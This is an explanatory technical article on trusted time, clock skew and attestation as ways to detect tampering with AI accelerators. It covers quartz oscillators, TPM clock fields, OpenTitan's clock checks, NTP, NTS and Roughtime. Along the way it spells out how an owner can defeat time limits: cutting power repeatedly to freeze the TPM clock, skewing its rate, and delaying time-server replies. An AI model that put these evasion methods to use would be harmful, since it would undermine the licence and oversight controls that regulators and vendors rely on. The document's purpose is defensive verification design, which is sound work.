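# Trusted time and clock skew as signs of hardware tampering

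## How devices keep time and why their clocks disagree

In computer security, trusted time is a time value that a device can hold or obtain and that the person controlling the device cannot falsify. Clock skew is the error in the rate at which a device's clock runs. If a chip can sign a statement of what its clock reads, an outside party can enforce deadlines on it. That party can also collect a series of readings, which may show signs of tampering if somebody has moved the chip, switched it off or replaced it with software that imitates it. The main application is to AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. A licence might allow a chip to run only until a certain date, or a regulator might want to know whether the chip is still where its owner declared it to be. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary computers, watch crystals, vehicles and small embedded devices,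 and it applies to accelerators only to the extent that the parts and circumstances are similar.

*Quartz Crystal Resonators and Oscillators For Frequency Control and Timing Applications* (Vig, 2004) describes a clock as a frequency source joined to a counting mechanism. The source produces regular events, the mechanism counts them, and the count divided by the source's nominal frequency gives the elapsed time. If the source runs fast, so does the clock, and a device with a single oscillator has nothing to compare that oscillator with.

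### From the crystal to the software clock

Most electronics keep time with a quartz crystal. Quartz is piezoelectric, meaning that a voltage deforms it and deforming it produces a voltage. An amplifier can therefore keep a small piece of quartz vibrating at a frequency that depends mainly on its cut and dimensions. The crystal and amplifier together form an oscillator. A computer usually has several oscillators, including a fast one in the megahertz range that drives the processor and a slow one at 32,768 Hz that drives the real-time clock, the counter that keeps the date on battery power while the machine is off. Because 32,768 is 2 to the power of 15, halving the frequency fifteen times gives one pulse per second.

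*SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of attacks on digital clocks, describes how a device turns clock cycles into the time of day. A hardware counter records the cycles since power-up, and a timer interrupts the processor after a preset number of them. In a PC processor, the counter is the timestamp counter, a register that counts at a fixed rate. Its value does not give the time of day, because it starts from zero at an arbitrary moment and its unit differs between machines. The operating system divides the count by the counter's frequency and adds a starting date to get a software clock, which it updates at regular interrupts called system ticks. Between ticks, when a program requests the time, the system reads the counter and adds the time elapsed since the last tick.

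The starting date has to come from a time server or from the real-time clock. *Crystal Oscillators in OSNMA-Enabled Receivers* (Ardizzon, Laurenti and colleagues, 2025) describes how some satellite-navigation receivers keep time with a good oscillator while on and a cheap, low-power one while off. At switch-on, such a receiver copies the time from the worse clock to the better one, so any error that built up while it was off enters the running clock.

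Operating systems also keep more than one software clock. Davis's *Time as an Attack Surface*, a white paper from the security firm NCC Group, distinguishes the wall clock from the monotonic clock. The wall clock follows the calendar, and the system may step it forwards or backwards, while the monotonic clock is used to measure intervals. On a virtual machine, both may depend on the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones.

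Different people can interfere with different layers of a device's timekeeping. Someone with access to the board can heat the crystal, disturb its supply voltage or, in a case that Nasrullah and Anwar cite, point a laser at it. An administrator can reset the real-time clock and the software clock with ordinary commands. Nasrullah and Anwar also sketch an attack on a self-driving car in which malicious code with an administrator's privileges runs several copies of the clock at different speeds and gives each sensor a different one. A hypervisor can shift or rescale the counter that a virtual machine reads, and whoever controls a router on the way to a time server can delay the server's messages. Much security work assumes that the attacker has only one of these kinds of access, but an owner who wants to deceive an outside party about a chip may well have all of them.

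### Offset, skew and drift

Let C(t) be what a clock reads at true time t, f(t) the actual frequency of its oscillator and f₀ the nominal one. Then:

- clock offset: θ(t) = C(t) − t
- clock skew: s(t) = dθ/dt = (f(t) − f₀) / f₀
- clock drift: d(t) = ds/dt

The skew equals the fractional frequency error because the clock advances by f/f₀ seconds in each true second. *BMAR* (Meier and Holz, 2023), a method for aligning recordings from wearable sensors, uses the same three terms. Many other writers use "drift" to mean the skew or the accumulated offset. The strict sense is worth keeping for tampering because a constant skew and a changing one call for different explanations.

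With a constant drift, the offset after a time t is

θ(t) = θ₀ + s₀t + ½dt²

plus whatever the environment and random noise contribute. Vig works an example with a watch that starts 0.5 seconds fast, gains 2 seconds a week, and loses a tenth of a second a week from that gain with every week that passes. After ten weeks it is 0.5 + 20 − 5 = 15.5 seconds fast.

Skews are small, so engineers state them in parts per million (ppm). One ppm is a microsecond per second, or 0.0864 seconds a day and about 31.5 seconds a year. A clock that is 20 ppm fast gains 1.7 seconds a day and about ten and a half minutes a year; at 100 ppm it gains 8.6 seconds a day and nearly 53 minutes a year. Skew can also be calculated from the crystal's frequency. *Stopwatch and Timer Calibrations*, a guide from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a stopwatch crystal rated at 32,768 Hz that actually vibrates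 at 32,767.5 Hz. Its skew is −0.5/32,768, or about −15 ppm, so the stopwatch loses 1.3 seconds a day.

### What sets a crystal's rate

Clocks disagree first because of manufacturing variation in their crystals. CTS's *TF32 Series Tuning Fork Crystal* (2017) is the datasheet for an ordinary 32,768 Hz crystal used in real-time clocks. It specifies a frequency tolerance of ±20 ppm at 25 °C for the standard grade. Two crystals from the same reel can therefore differ by up to 40 ppm while both are within specification, and their clocks can drift apart by about 3.5 seconds a day.

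Temperature moves the rate from there. A tuning-fork crystal, so called after the shape of the quartz, runs fastest at one temperature and slows down on both sides of it:

Δs = β(T − T₀)²

The CTS datasheet gives β = −0.034 ± 0.006 ppm per degree squared and a turnover temperature T₀ of 25 °C, with a range of 20 to 30 °C. At 45 °C, a typical crystal is 20 degrees from its turnover point, so its frequency changes by −0.034 × 400 = −13.6 ppm, and the clock loses about 1.2 seconds a day relative to its rate at 25 °C. Within these tolerances, the loss at 45 °C could be as little as 6.3 ppm or as much as 25 ppm. For a hot enclosure at 85 °C, typical values from Microchip's *32.768 kHz Crystal Oscillator Temperature Drift* (β = −0.035, T₀ = 25 °C) give a change of −126 ppm, or a loss of almost 11 seconds a day.

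The shape of the curve limits how well an observer can infer temperature from skew. A crystal slows by the same 13.6 ppm at 5 °C as at 45 °C. Near the turnover point the curve is almost flat, so warming from 25 to 28 °C slows the crystal by only 0.3 ppm, while warming from 45 to 48 °C slows it by another 4.4 ppm. The temperature effect also adds to the manufacturing error, so a crystal that runs 20 ppm fast at 25 °C is still 6.4 ppm fast at 45 °C. The observer therefore needs a history of that particular crystal.

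This parabola describes the crystal in the real-time clock. Faster crystals commonly use the AT-cut. Vig's plots show that its curve is S-shaped, with two turning points, and depends strongly on the exact angle of the cut. A timestamp counter and a real-time clock in the same machine can therefore respond quite differently to the same rise in temperature.

Ageing shifts a crystal's frequency more slowly, as molecules settle on the crystal or leave it and stresses in its mounting relax. A 5 MHz resonator is about a million molecular layers thick, so Vig estimates that one added layer shifts its frequency by about 1 ppm. CTS allows a shift of up to ±3 ppm in the first year. The yearly change then tends to shrink, though Ardizzon and colleagues note that it can reverse sign after several years and that ageing continues while the device is unused.

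Supply voltage affects a crystal's frequency through the surrounding circuit, whose capacitance pulls the frequency slightly and can change with voltage. Designers use this effect in voltage-controlled oscillators, some of which have a tuning range of 50 ppm. Vig warns that making an oscillator easier to tune also makes it easier to disturb by accident. His tutorial also lists humidity, magnetic fields, radiation and acceleration as influences. Acceleration shifts the frequency of a watch crystal by parts in ten million per g, so turning a device upside down, a change of 2 g, can alter its clock rate by some tenths of a ppm. According to NIST, a power interruption can also leave a frequency shift that fades over hours or days.

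Despite these influences, a crystal's rate indoors usually varies over only a small part of its tolerance band. NIST tracked two cheap stopwatches for more than a month in a laboratory at about 23 °C. One ran 8 ppm off, but its average rate typically changed by only about 0.1 ppm from one week to the next. The other was off by 0.5 ppm and varied by about 0.07 ppm. The first stopwatch's error was thus about eighty times its weekly variation, and this kind of stability is why skew is interesting as a way to identify a device. Two stopwatches in a steady room are weak evidence, though, and the skews that researchers have measured on real computers are stronger evidence.

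### Better oscillators

Engineers can avoid much of this error by paying for a better clock. A temperature-compensated oscillator measures its own temperature and applies a correcting voltage. An oven-controlled oscillator heats the crystal to the turning point of its frequency-temperature curve and holds it there. A chip-scale atomic clock corrects a crystal using a resonance in an atomic vapour, whose frequency does not depend on how the quartz is cut. The quartz figures below are the orders of magnitude that Ardizzon and colleagues give for working conditions. The atomic figures come from Microchip, which sells such a clock.

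| Oscillator | Typical rate error | Resulting error per day | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quartz | over 10 ppm | over 0.9 s | under 1 mW |
| Temperature-compensated quartz | about 1 ppm | about 0.09 s | about 1 mW |
| Oven-controlled quartz | about 0.1 ppm | about 0.009 s | over 1 W |
| Chip-scale atomic clock | up to 0.0003 ppm from temperature (−40 to +80 °C); ageing under 0.0009 ppm a month | up to 0.00003 s from temperature | under 0.12 W |

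Atomic clocks do better in gentler conditions than the last row suggests. According to *Doppler Shift Mitigation in a Chip-Scale Atomic Beam Clock* (2025), existing chip-scale atomic clocks can keep microsecond-level time for about a day without outside correction. Silicon clocks may catch up. In *A micromechanical frequency reference with parts-per-trillion holdover stability*, Yan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a clock from a vibrating silicon plate 0.3 mm across and reached a stability of 8 parts per trillion over averaging times of eight hours, comparable with the atomic devices. A laboratory amplifier processed the signal, so the clock is not yet a circuit-board component. The stability figure also measures only how little the clock's rate changes, so the clock could still run consistently fast or slow.

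None of these numbers comes from an AI accelerator. The row that applies to a given accelerator depends on the oscillators on its board, so a verifier would have to identify them before setting any threshold.

### Signed readings and false time

Attestation gives an outside party without physical access to a device partial grounds for believing what the device reports. The verifier, the party that judges the report, sends the device a fresh random number called a nonce. The device puts the nonce in a report with a description of its own state, typically a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs the report with a private key held inside the hardware. The verifier then checks that the signature matches a key the manufacturer vouches for, that the described state is acceptable, and that the nonce is the one it sent, so that an old report is rejected.

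Suppose the report also includes a clock reading C. If the verifier sent the nonce at time t₁ and received the report at t₂, and the device read its clock after the nonce arrived, the offset at the moment of reading was between C − t₂ and C − t₁. An 80-millisecond round trip therefore narrows the offset to an 80-millisecond range. However, the signature proves only that a certain key signed C, not that the device read C from its clock after the nonce arrived. If the operating system supplied C, the owner could have chosen it. Davis makes the related point that protected execution environments often take their supposedly trusted time from an unprotected clock outside.

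Nasrullah and Anwar start from four properties of an ideal clock: it never runs backwards, it keeps a constant rate, its rate matches the reference clock's, and it counts from the same starting date. They then sort the attacks an owner or intruder could make on a clock by their effect on the time.

In "time travel" the clock jumps, which puts a step in the offset. For example, a customer might set a device back before signing a contract electronically, so that the signature appears to predate an unfavourable clause. In "time warping" the clock runs too fast or too slow, so the skew is wrong and the offset keeps growing. A laser aimed at the crystal of an industrial controller has this effect. In "increased uncertainty" the long-run rate stays roughly right, but the individual readings scatter. Some databases, such as Google's Spanner, space out transactions by at least the uncertainty of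 their clocks, so an attacker who inflates the uncertainty slows the whole database down.

The classification also covers delay attacks and frozen clocks. In a delay attack, someone holds back genuine time messages so that the receiver misjudges the time. A fixed delay causes a jump, a steadily growing delay changes the rate, and an irregular delay adds uncertainty. Freezing a clock counts as an extreme warp, with a skew of minus one million ppm for as long as the freeze lasts, although Davis treats it as a separate danger.

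The size of a clock error matters as much as its kind. Davis is particularly worried about small, persistent changes of rate, because systems tolerate them as normal error. The worry is justified for protocols that depend on close synchronisation, but mostly not for licences, because slowing a clock by 20 ppm extends a thirty-day licence by only 52 seconds. To double the thirty days, an owner would have to run the clock at half speed. That is a skew of −500,000 ppm, far more than any temperature in the CTS crystal's operating range would cause.

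A device's clock needs protection because an owner who can set it at will can defeat expiry dates, usage limits and checks that messages are fresh. The clock's error is also evidence about the device, since it depends on a particular piece of quartz, the quartz's temperature and the clock's history of interruptions. An accurate clock that is unaffected by its surroundings is better for enforcing deadlines, but an investigator learns more from a cheap crystal with a large error of its own and a strong response to heat.

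## Protected clocks inside chips and the time values they sign

A signed clock reading is no more reliable than the register it came from. In *Applications and Challenges in Securing Time*, Anwar and Srivastava examine the timers of an Intel machine, including the timestamp counter, and conclude that privileged software can rewrite or control them. They add that timers on Arm and other processors have the same weakness. For an outside party to rely on the readings, the chip has to keep the clock out of reach of the owner's software, handle power cuts, and detect interference with the oscillator.

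### Protection from software and power cuts

Some processors contain counters that the operating system need not control. Nasrullah and Anwar give two examples in *Trusted Timing Services with TIMEGUARD*. Arm processors have a physical counter that TrustZone, the protected part of the processor, can configure to run at a fixed rate and never go backwards. RISC-V processors have a fixed-rate counter called mtime, and the most privileged layer of software controls access to it. These controls protect only the counter itself, because a program outside the protected part usually gets its reading through the operating system, which can hold the reading back even if it cannot alter it.

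A counter of this kind normally resets when the processor loses power, so it cannot measure how long the machine was off. A secure real-time clock keeps running because it has its own battery and power domain, a part of the chip with a separate supply. An owner can still remove the battery or wait for it to run down, so the clock also needs a flag that marks the time as invalid after a loss of supply and that the owner's software cannot clear. Otherwise the owner could remove the battery, put it back and enter any date.

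A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component, often a separate small chip, that stores keys and signs statements about the machine it belongs to. *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), a specification from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, allows manufacturers to power the timing circuit separately from the rest of the TPM. The circuit must reliably indicate whether it has lost power, been reset or stopped advancing. The specification does not require a battery, however, so a compliant TPM may be unable to measure how long an outage lasted.

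Designers can also use a register that software can move forwards but not back, so a licence that has expired according to the register stays expired. The register needs no battery, only memory that keeps its contents without power. But it can still fall behind the real time. If the owner switches the machine off for a month, the register is a month slow afterwards, and the licence lasts a month longer than it should.

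### Comparing one clock with another

Blocking software access to a clock does not protect its oscillator, but a chip with two oscillators can check one against the other. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, does this in a block called the clock manager.

OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* groups the chip's clocks by how much control software has over them. Software can switch off the clocks of ordinary peripherals, but it cannot influence the clocks of timers and security modules while the chip is active. The circuits that divide a fast clock into slower ones are hardwired, so malicious code cannot change the ratio. Software can switch the chip to an external clock, which would let an owner supply any frequency, but only in life-cycle states that permit hardware debugging, such as development or return for repair.

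The frequency check uses a slow, always-on clock that runs at 100 to 200 kHz. During each cycle of this clock, the clock manager counts the cycles of a faster clock and compares the count with a minimum and a maximum set by software. With a 24 MHz clock and a 200 kHz always-on clock, the expected count is 24,000,000 / 200,000 = 120. The count is a whole number, so the smallest error the circuit can detect is about one part in 120, or 0.83%. According to OpenTitan's documentation, the circuit will not detect a deviation while the real frequency is between 23.8 and 24.2 MHz.

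A second check tests for stopped clocks. The clock manager passes a signal back and forth between circuits on the fast clock and circuits on the always-on clock, and raises an error if the exchange takes too long. The detection window is about two to four always-on cycles, or 10 to 20 microseconds at 200 kHz. The circuit may miss much shorter stops.

A chip's thresholds can be much wider than the smallest error it can detect. OpenTitan's *Registers*, for the Darjeeling version, gives a default minimum of 118 counts and a default maximum of 138, so the highest permitted frequency is 17% above the lowest. Software can set tighter limits and then lock them. Later software cannot undo the lock, loosen the limits or turn the measurement off. If a count is outside the limits, the clock manager records which clock failed and raises an alert that OpenTitan classes as recoverable.

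The lock depends on registers keeping their contents. The clock manager currently keeps its state during deep sleep, but OpenTitan's *Clock Manager HWIP Technical Specification* describes a planned change that will switch most of it off to save power. Its registers will then lose their values, and software will have to set them again each time the chip wakes. Whoever controls that software will have a new chance to choose the limits.

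An error of 0.83% is 8,300 ppm, while the watch crystal in the previous section slowed by only about 126 ppm at 85 °C. A comparison this coarse would not detect a hot enclosure, let alone distinguish one crystal from another. Because the circuit measures only the ratio of the two clocks' speeds, it would detect an owner who halved the speed of the measured clock to double the life of a licence, but not one who slowed both clocks by the same proportion.

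The measurement is coarse because it is fast. Counting for longer gives a finer result. A million cycles of a 24 MHz clock take about 42 milliseconds, and an error of one count is then only 1 ppm. Commercial timing chips already compare clocks at this level of detail. The datasheet for one of them, Texas Instruments' *LMK05318B-Q1* (2024), describes a monitor that checks incoming clocks against the chip's own crystal and flags any whose error exceeds a limit set in ppm. The monitor uses the crystal as an error-free reference, so if the crystal drifts, correct incoming clocks will appear wrong. A security chip with a similar monitor and a good second oscillator could report much subtler interference than OpenTitan's clock manager can.

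### The time data in a TPM quote

The TPM is the best-documented device that signs readings of its own clock. When a verifier asks for a quote, the TPM signs a statement about the software the machine has loaded. TCG's specification requires every quote to include four items of time data.

| Field | When it advances or changes | What happens without power | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
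| Clock | Every millisecond while the timing circuit runs | Normally stops, then resumes from the last stored value | Set it forwards, change its rate, or return it to zero by clearing the TPM |
| resetCount | At each start-up that discards the TPM's earlier state, such as a reboot | Keeps its value | Raise it by rebooting, or return it to zero by clearing the TPM |
| restartCount | At each return from sleep or hibernation, and when the machine starts a freshly measured environment without rebooting | Keeps its value until the next reset, which sets it to zero | Raise it by suspending the machine, or zero it by rebooting |
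| Safe | Turns to "no" after a power cut without an orderly shutdown, and back to "yes" when the TPM next stores Clock | Shows afterwards whether Clock may be repeating old values | Turn it to "no" by cutting the power |

The TPM also keeps a simpler value called Time, the number of milliseconds for which its timing circuit has had power. Time returns to zero when that power fails, and the command that sets Clock forwards does not affect it. A quote does not include Time, so a verifier has to request it with a separate signed command, TPM2_GetTime. TPM2_ReadClock returns the same values without a signature, so its output proves nothing to an outsider. Administrators can use *tpm2_readclock(1)* from tpm2-tools to print that output in readable form.

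A TPM may disguise the two counters, a precaution TCG took because the time data can identify a machine. The difference between Clock and Time, for example, is likely to be distinctive for as long as the machine stays on. If the signing key belongs to the owner's set of keys, the TPM adds a number specific to that key to the counters before signing. The number stays the same for the life of the key, so a verifier can tell that a counter has changed between two quotes but cannot learn its true value.

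The memory that holds Clock during a power cut can wear out from repeated writes, so the TPM counts in working memory and copies the value to permanent memory only at intervals of up to 2²² milliseconds, or about 70 minutes. In an orderly shutdown, the operating system notifies the TPM, which then stores the exact value. If the power fails just before a copy is due, Clock can restart from a value more than an hour old and repeat readings it has already given. The "safe" flag is then set to "no" until the next copy, to show that readings may be repeats.

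"Safe" therefore means only that the reading is not a repeat. If an owner shuts a machine down properly and leaves it off for a week, Clock will be a week behind the true time when the machine restarts, and the flag can still be "yes". TCG expects the operating system to make one large correction after start-up and small ones later, so the accuracy of Clock depends on the software that manages it.

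An owner can use the storage interval to stop Clock almost completely. In the method TCG describes, the owner switches the machine on, uses the time-limited key for less than one interval, and cuts the power without a shutdown. Repeating this makes Clock go through the same hour each time, so the key never expires. A verifier who checks only Clock will miss the attack, but resetCount rises at each start and the flag is set to "no". TCG suggests accounting for restarts in the key's limit, for example by allowing access for 20 minutes or two reboots, whichever comes first.

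The owner can also change the speed of the clock. TCG requires an unadjusted TPM clock to keep within only 15% of the true rate. That is 150,000 ppm, or 7,500 times the tolerance of the watch crystal in the previous section. To compensate for such poor oscillators, software authorised by the machine's owner or firmware can adjust the rate by up to about 15%. But the owner can also use this adjustment to make the error worse. If the oscillator is 15% fast and the owner speeds up the clock by another 15%, Clock runs at 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.3225 times the true rate.

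TCG's 2019 text gives this worst case as 32.5%, fast or slow, and TCG's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025) gives it as a factor of about 1.33. Both figures are slightly rounded, and the slow case is smaller, at 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, or about 28% slow. At that rate a thirty-day licence would last 41 and a half days. Most owners could not reach this extreme, because it requires an oscillator at the edge of its tolerance and TCG says a TPM should not accept adjustments larger than its own design tolerance.

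The adjustment matters more to a verifier who wants to use skew as evidence. tpm2-tools' *tpm2_clockrateadjust(1)* documents an ordinary command that slows or speeds up the clock in steps of three sizes, and TCG lets each manufacturer choose those sizes. The skew visible in a series of quotes is therefore the oscillator's error plus any correction applied by software. The 2025 specification also allows the TPM to discard the correction when it loses power, so the skew may change suddenly after a reboot even though the oscillator and the machine have not changed.

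The signature also gives little information about where the time came from. TCG lets a TPM take its frequency from an internal source, an external source, or the environment in which it runs, but a TPM with an unreliable external source must have its own clock. Some TPMs are software rather than separate chips. The TPM code in the Android source tree reads the system clock unless the builder defines a hardware clock, and it includes a comment with an instruction to substitute a hardware timer. If a manufacturer ignored this instruction, the TPM would sign a time from the operating system. A verifier needs to know which implementation produced a quote before relying on its time fields.

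The TPM's usefulness is also limited because its clock is slow to read. Anwar and Srivastava report that an application waits almost 32 milliseconds for a reading, even though the clock counts in single milliseconds. They conclude that the clock is unsuitable for tasks such as timestamping network packets. The delay does not matter for a licence measured in days.

### Time claims and fresh reports

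The Entity Attestation Token is a general format that any device, not only a TPM, can use to make signed statements about itself, called claims. The IETF, the main standards body for the internet, published it as RFC 9711 in 2025. Three of the claims concern time: uptime is the number of seconds since the device last started, boot count is the number of times it has started, and issue time is when it collected its claims and signed the token. Designers choose which claims a product will use, so a token can meet the standard without including uptime or boot count.

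The issue time has two limitations as evidence. It is a whole number of seconds because the standard forbids fractions, so comparing two readings can introduce an error of up to a second. The readings have to be nearly twelve days apart before that error shrinks to 1 ppm of the interval. The issue time also dates only the token, not everything in it. The IETF warns that a device may have stored some of the information for days, such as a position it calculated when it last received a satellite signal. Such claims have their own timestamps, which a verifier has to check to find out where a chip is now.

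The operating system may have set the date, so a verifier needs another way to tell that a report is fresh. RFC 9334, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, describes three. The verifier can send a nonce, as in the previous section. The device can include a timestamp from a clock synchronised with the verifier's. Or a server can send every device a new identifier at intervals, so that a report with the current one must be recent. Only the timestamp method requires a trustworthy clock on the device.

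*Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation* (Fuchs, Birkholz and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to date reports without a nonce. A trusted server issues signed timestamps. When the device's TPM signs a report, the device includes one of these timestamps in place of the nonce, which ties the TPM's own count to the calendar. The device can then produce reports while offline, and a verifier can examine them later. A log of these reports can show what state the device was in on a past date, whereas a nonce shows only that it was in an acceptable state when it answered. The proposal was a draft that expired in January 2023 without becoming a standard.

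In this scheme the timestamp proves that the device signed the report after the server issued the timestamp. The device's own count measures the time between the two. If a TPM reports that ten hours have passed and its owner has slowed it by 28%, the true figure is nearly fourteen hours. Frequent contact with the server keeps this error small but gives up some of the advantage of working offline.

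The HAT proposal, a newer draft hosted by LF Decentralized Trust Labs, measures durations instead of dates. A device asks its TPM for a signed time before and after a computation. The verifier checks both signatures, confirms that the clock ran without interruption, and subtracts the first reading from the second. The draft is meant for cases where the adversary is the machine's operator, who is authorized to change the rate of the TPM's clock. With the clock at its fastest, a computation that appears to take an hour could have taken 45 minutes. The operator could also move the TPM's Clock value forward between the readings, so the verifier should subtract the Time values, which such a jump doesn't change.

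### What accelerators report, and what arrival times add

None of these standards determines what an AI accelerator signs. For Nvidia and AMD accelerators, and for chips that use Caliptra, that depends on the product's attestation format. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its keys and checks the first software it loads. A verifier cannot assume that any of these chips signs a clock value. If a report does have a time field, the verifier still has to find out which oscillator drives it and who can set it.

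A date that arrives with an accelerator's report may well come from a different clock. Often a separate service checks the report and issues a signed token with the result. The IETF standard allows an issue time in these tokens too, but that time shows when the service created the token and gives no information about the accelerator's oscillator.

The server that holds the accelerator may have a TPM, and the TPM's signed time could accompany the accelerator's report. The IETF warns that if the two reports are sent together but not nested, an attacker can replace one with a good report from another device. Its standard lets one token contain another, with the inner token signed by a component that has its own key, and this nesting prevents substitution in transit. The time still comes from the server, so an owner who moves the accelerator to another server gives it a new clock history.

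If the accelerator signs a nonce but no time value, the verifier can still tell that the accelerator's key produced the signature after the nonce was sent and before the report arrived. If the key is still inside the chip, the chip was on and reachable then. Fuchs and colleagues call this implicit timekeeping because it relies only on the verifier's own clock, which the chip's owner cannot falsify.

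The evidence covers only the moments of contact. An accelerator that answers a challenge every hour could be off for most of each hour, and an owner who knows the schedule can switch it on for each challenge. Unpredictable challenges make this harder. A missing answer is ambiguous because the chip may be off, the network may have failed or the owner may have blocked the request.

If an accelerator sends reports on its own schedule, their arrival times show the skew of whichever clock drives that schedule, even if the reports contain no time field. For example, if it sends a report every 3,600 seconds by a clock that is 20 ppm slow, the reports will arrive 72 milliseconds further apart than they should. Nonces alone do not show this skew, because the verifier chooses when to send them.

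In practice that clock may belong to the server, and if the server regularly corrects it over the network, little skew will remain to measure. The owner can also hold back reports to create any pattern of delays. If the reports have no nonce or other proof of freshness, the owner can record them and release them later.

A verifier could instead set a task that takes a known number of clock cycles and measure how long the chip takes to answer. A one-hour task would take 72 milliseconds longer on a chip whose clock was 20 ppm slow. But accelerators change their operating frequency with load and temperature by far more than 20 ppm, so the delay would reveal something about the crystal only if the task's speed depended on a fixed-rate clock.

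## Getting authenticated time over a network

A device whose clock is inaccurate or has lost power can ask a time server for the time. But the reply has to cross a network, and an accelerator's owner usually controls at least the part nearest the device. Cryptography can let the device detect any change to the reply, but the owner can still delay it.

### The two-way exchange and its error

Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which uses four timestamps to estimate the offset between a device's clock and a server's. The device reads t₁ from its clock as it sends a request. The server reads t₂ from its clock when the request arrives and t₃ when it sends the reply, which contains both values. The device reads t₄ when the reply arrives.

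Suppose the server's clock is correct, the device's clock has an offset θ, the request takes a seconds to arrive and the reply takes b seconds. Then t₁ is the true sending time plus θ, and t₂ is the true sending time plus a, so

t₁ − t₂ = θ − a

For the reply, the same reasoning gives

t₄ − t₃ = θ + b

The device cannot measure a or b separately, so it averages the two differences:

θ′ = ½[(t₁ − t₂) + (t₄ − t₃)] = θ + ½(b − a)

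The estimate θ′ is exact if both journeys take equally long. Otherwise it is wrong by half the difference between them. The device can measure the sum of the two journeys, which is the round trip without the server's processing time:

δ = (t₄ − t₁) − (t₃ − t₂) = a + b

Neither journey can take less than zero seconds, so the error is at most δ/2. (Documents on NTP usually subtract the device's clock from the server's, which only reverses the sign of the offset.)

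If a device's clock is exactly right and the device is 20 milliseconds away from a server that takes 1 millisecond to answer, the timestamps are 0, 20, 21 and 41 milliseconds. The estimated offset is zero and the round trip is 40 milliseconds. If somebody holds the reply back for 300 milliseconds, the last timestamp becomes 341 and the estimated offset becomes ½(−20 + 320) = 150 milliseconds, so the device sets its correct clock back by 150 milliseconds. The round trip is now 340 milliseconds, and the error is within the limit of half that, 170 milliseconds.

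Delaying the reply by d shifts the estimate by d/2, and delaying the request by d shifts it by −d/2. An owner who wants a licence to last longer would delay the replies, because that makes the clock slow.

### What signatures leave open

A signature does not stop a delay attack, because the delayed reply is genuine. The signature proves that t₂ and t₃ came from the server but gives no information about a and b. The device can still limit the error by refusing any reply whose round trip takes too long. A limit of one second keeps the error to at most half a second.

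Knowing the distance to the server can narrow the range further. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a message needs at least 15 milliseconds to reach a server 3,000 kilometres away. If the round trip takes 40 milliseconds, the error is at most 5 milliseconds, which is half the round trip minus the 15-millisecond minimum. Because of this minimum travel time, round-trip times can also be evidence of a device's location.

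An attacker can also use delays to imitate a wrong clock rate, and this also works against enclaves that calibrate their timers over a network. Suppose a device asks for the time every hour and the attacker holds each reply 144 milliseconds longer than the one before. The estimated offset then grows by 72 milliseconds an hour, as it would if the clock ran 20 ppm fast. If the device rejects round trips longer than one second, the attacker has to stop within seven hours. But imitating a skew of 0.1 ppm takes only 0.72 milliseconds of extra delay per hour, so the attacker could continue for almost eight weeks.

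These limits hold only if the device can measure how long it waited. An owner who can slow or stop the device's clock during the exchange can hide a delay of any length.

*Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization* (Narula and Humphreys, 2018) gives the conditions under which a device can rule out such errors. It shows that one-way time signals are always open to attack, because an attacker can record the signal and replay it later, and the receiver has no round trip to measure. In a two-way exchange, both sides must send messages that an attacker cannot predict, or the attacker could prepare answers in advance. The attacker must also have no shortcut that reduces the travel time by more than the tolerated error. The device must know beforehand how long the round trip should take and be able to measure it to within that error. A private cable of fixed length can meet this last condition.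 Internet delays often vary by milliseconds, so over the internet a device can rule out only errors larger than the normal variation.

### Network Time Security

Ordinary NTP does not protect the content of its messages. *NTS* (Obleukhov, 2026), an account of Meta's public time service, points out that NTP has gone without authentication since 1985. The device sends 48 bytes, receives 48 bytes back and accepts them without proof of who sent them.

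Network Time Security (NTS), which the IETF published as RFC 8915 in 2020, authenticates network time in two phases. In the first, the device opens an encrypted connection to a key server and checks its certificate, as a browser does with a website. The device and server agree on two secret keys, one for messages in each direction. The server also gives the device eight cookies, which are pieces of encrypted data from which only the server can recover the keys. The connection then closes.

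After that, the device sends normal NTP requests. Each one carries a unique identifier, a cookie and an authenticator, which is a short code computed from the message and a secret key. The server recovers the keys from the cookie, so it does not have to store anything about its clients. Its reply repeats the identifier and includes its own authenticator and new encrypted cookies. The device rejects a forged reply because the authenticator is invalid, and a replayed one because the identifier does not match its request.

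NTS still depends on the server to give the correct time. The device and the server hold the same secret keys, so either could have computed any authenticator. A device that receives a false time therefore cannot prove to anyone else that the server sent it. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) notes that NTS has no mechanism for observing whether servers behave correctly.

A device also needs to know the approximate date before it can use NTS, because it has to check that the server's certificate is within its validity period. Obleukhov describes two common workarounds and considers both bad. The device can skip the date check until it has set its clock, which leaves it unprotected when it is most exposed. Or the issuer and the device can both extend the validity period by a few minutes, which helps only if the clock is nearly right.

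The problem is growing because certificate lifetimes are getting shorter. The maximum lifetime of publicly trusted certificates fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. A device whose clock is 60 days slow can still accept many 398-day certificates, but it will reject every unexpired 47-day certificate as not yet valid.

### A Roughtime exchange

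Roughtime is a protocol that gives a device the time to within a few seconds, even if the device starts without knowing the date. It also lets the device prove when a server has sent the wrong time. The device begins with a list of servers and their long-term public keys. It sends one of the servers a request containing a random 32-byte nonce and, normally, a hash of the public key it expects the server to use.

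Signing every reply separately would take a lot of computation, so the server can collect several requests and sign once for all of them. It does this with a Merkle tree, which condenses many values into one. The tree uses a hash function H, which turns any data into a 32-byte fingerprint. Finding different data with the same fingerprint is not feasible.

For a batch of four requests, the server computes a fingerprint of each, h₁ to h₄. It hashes them in pairs to get h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), then hashes those to get the root, H(h₁₂, h₃₄), and signs the root together with the time. The device that sent request 1 receives h₂ and h₃₄ with the signed root. It computes h₁ from its own request, then h₁₂, then the root. If the result matches the signed root, the server signed after receiving the request. Doubling the batch adds one 32-byte value to each reply, so a device in a batch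 of 1,024 receives ten values.

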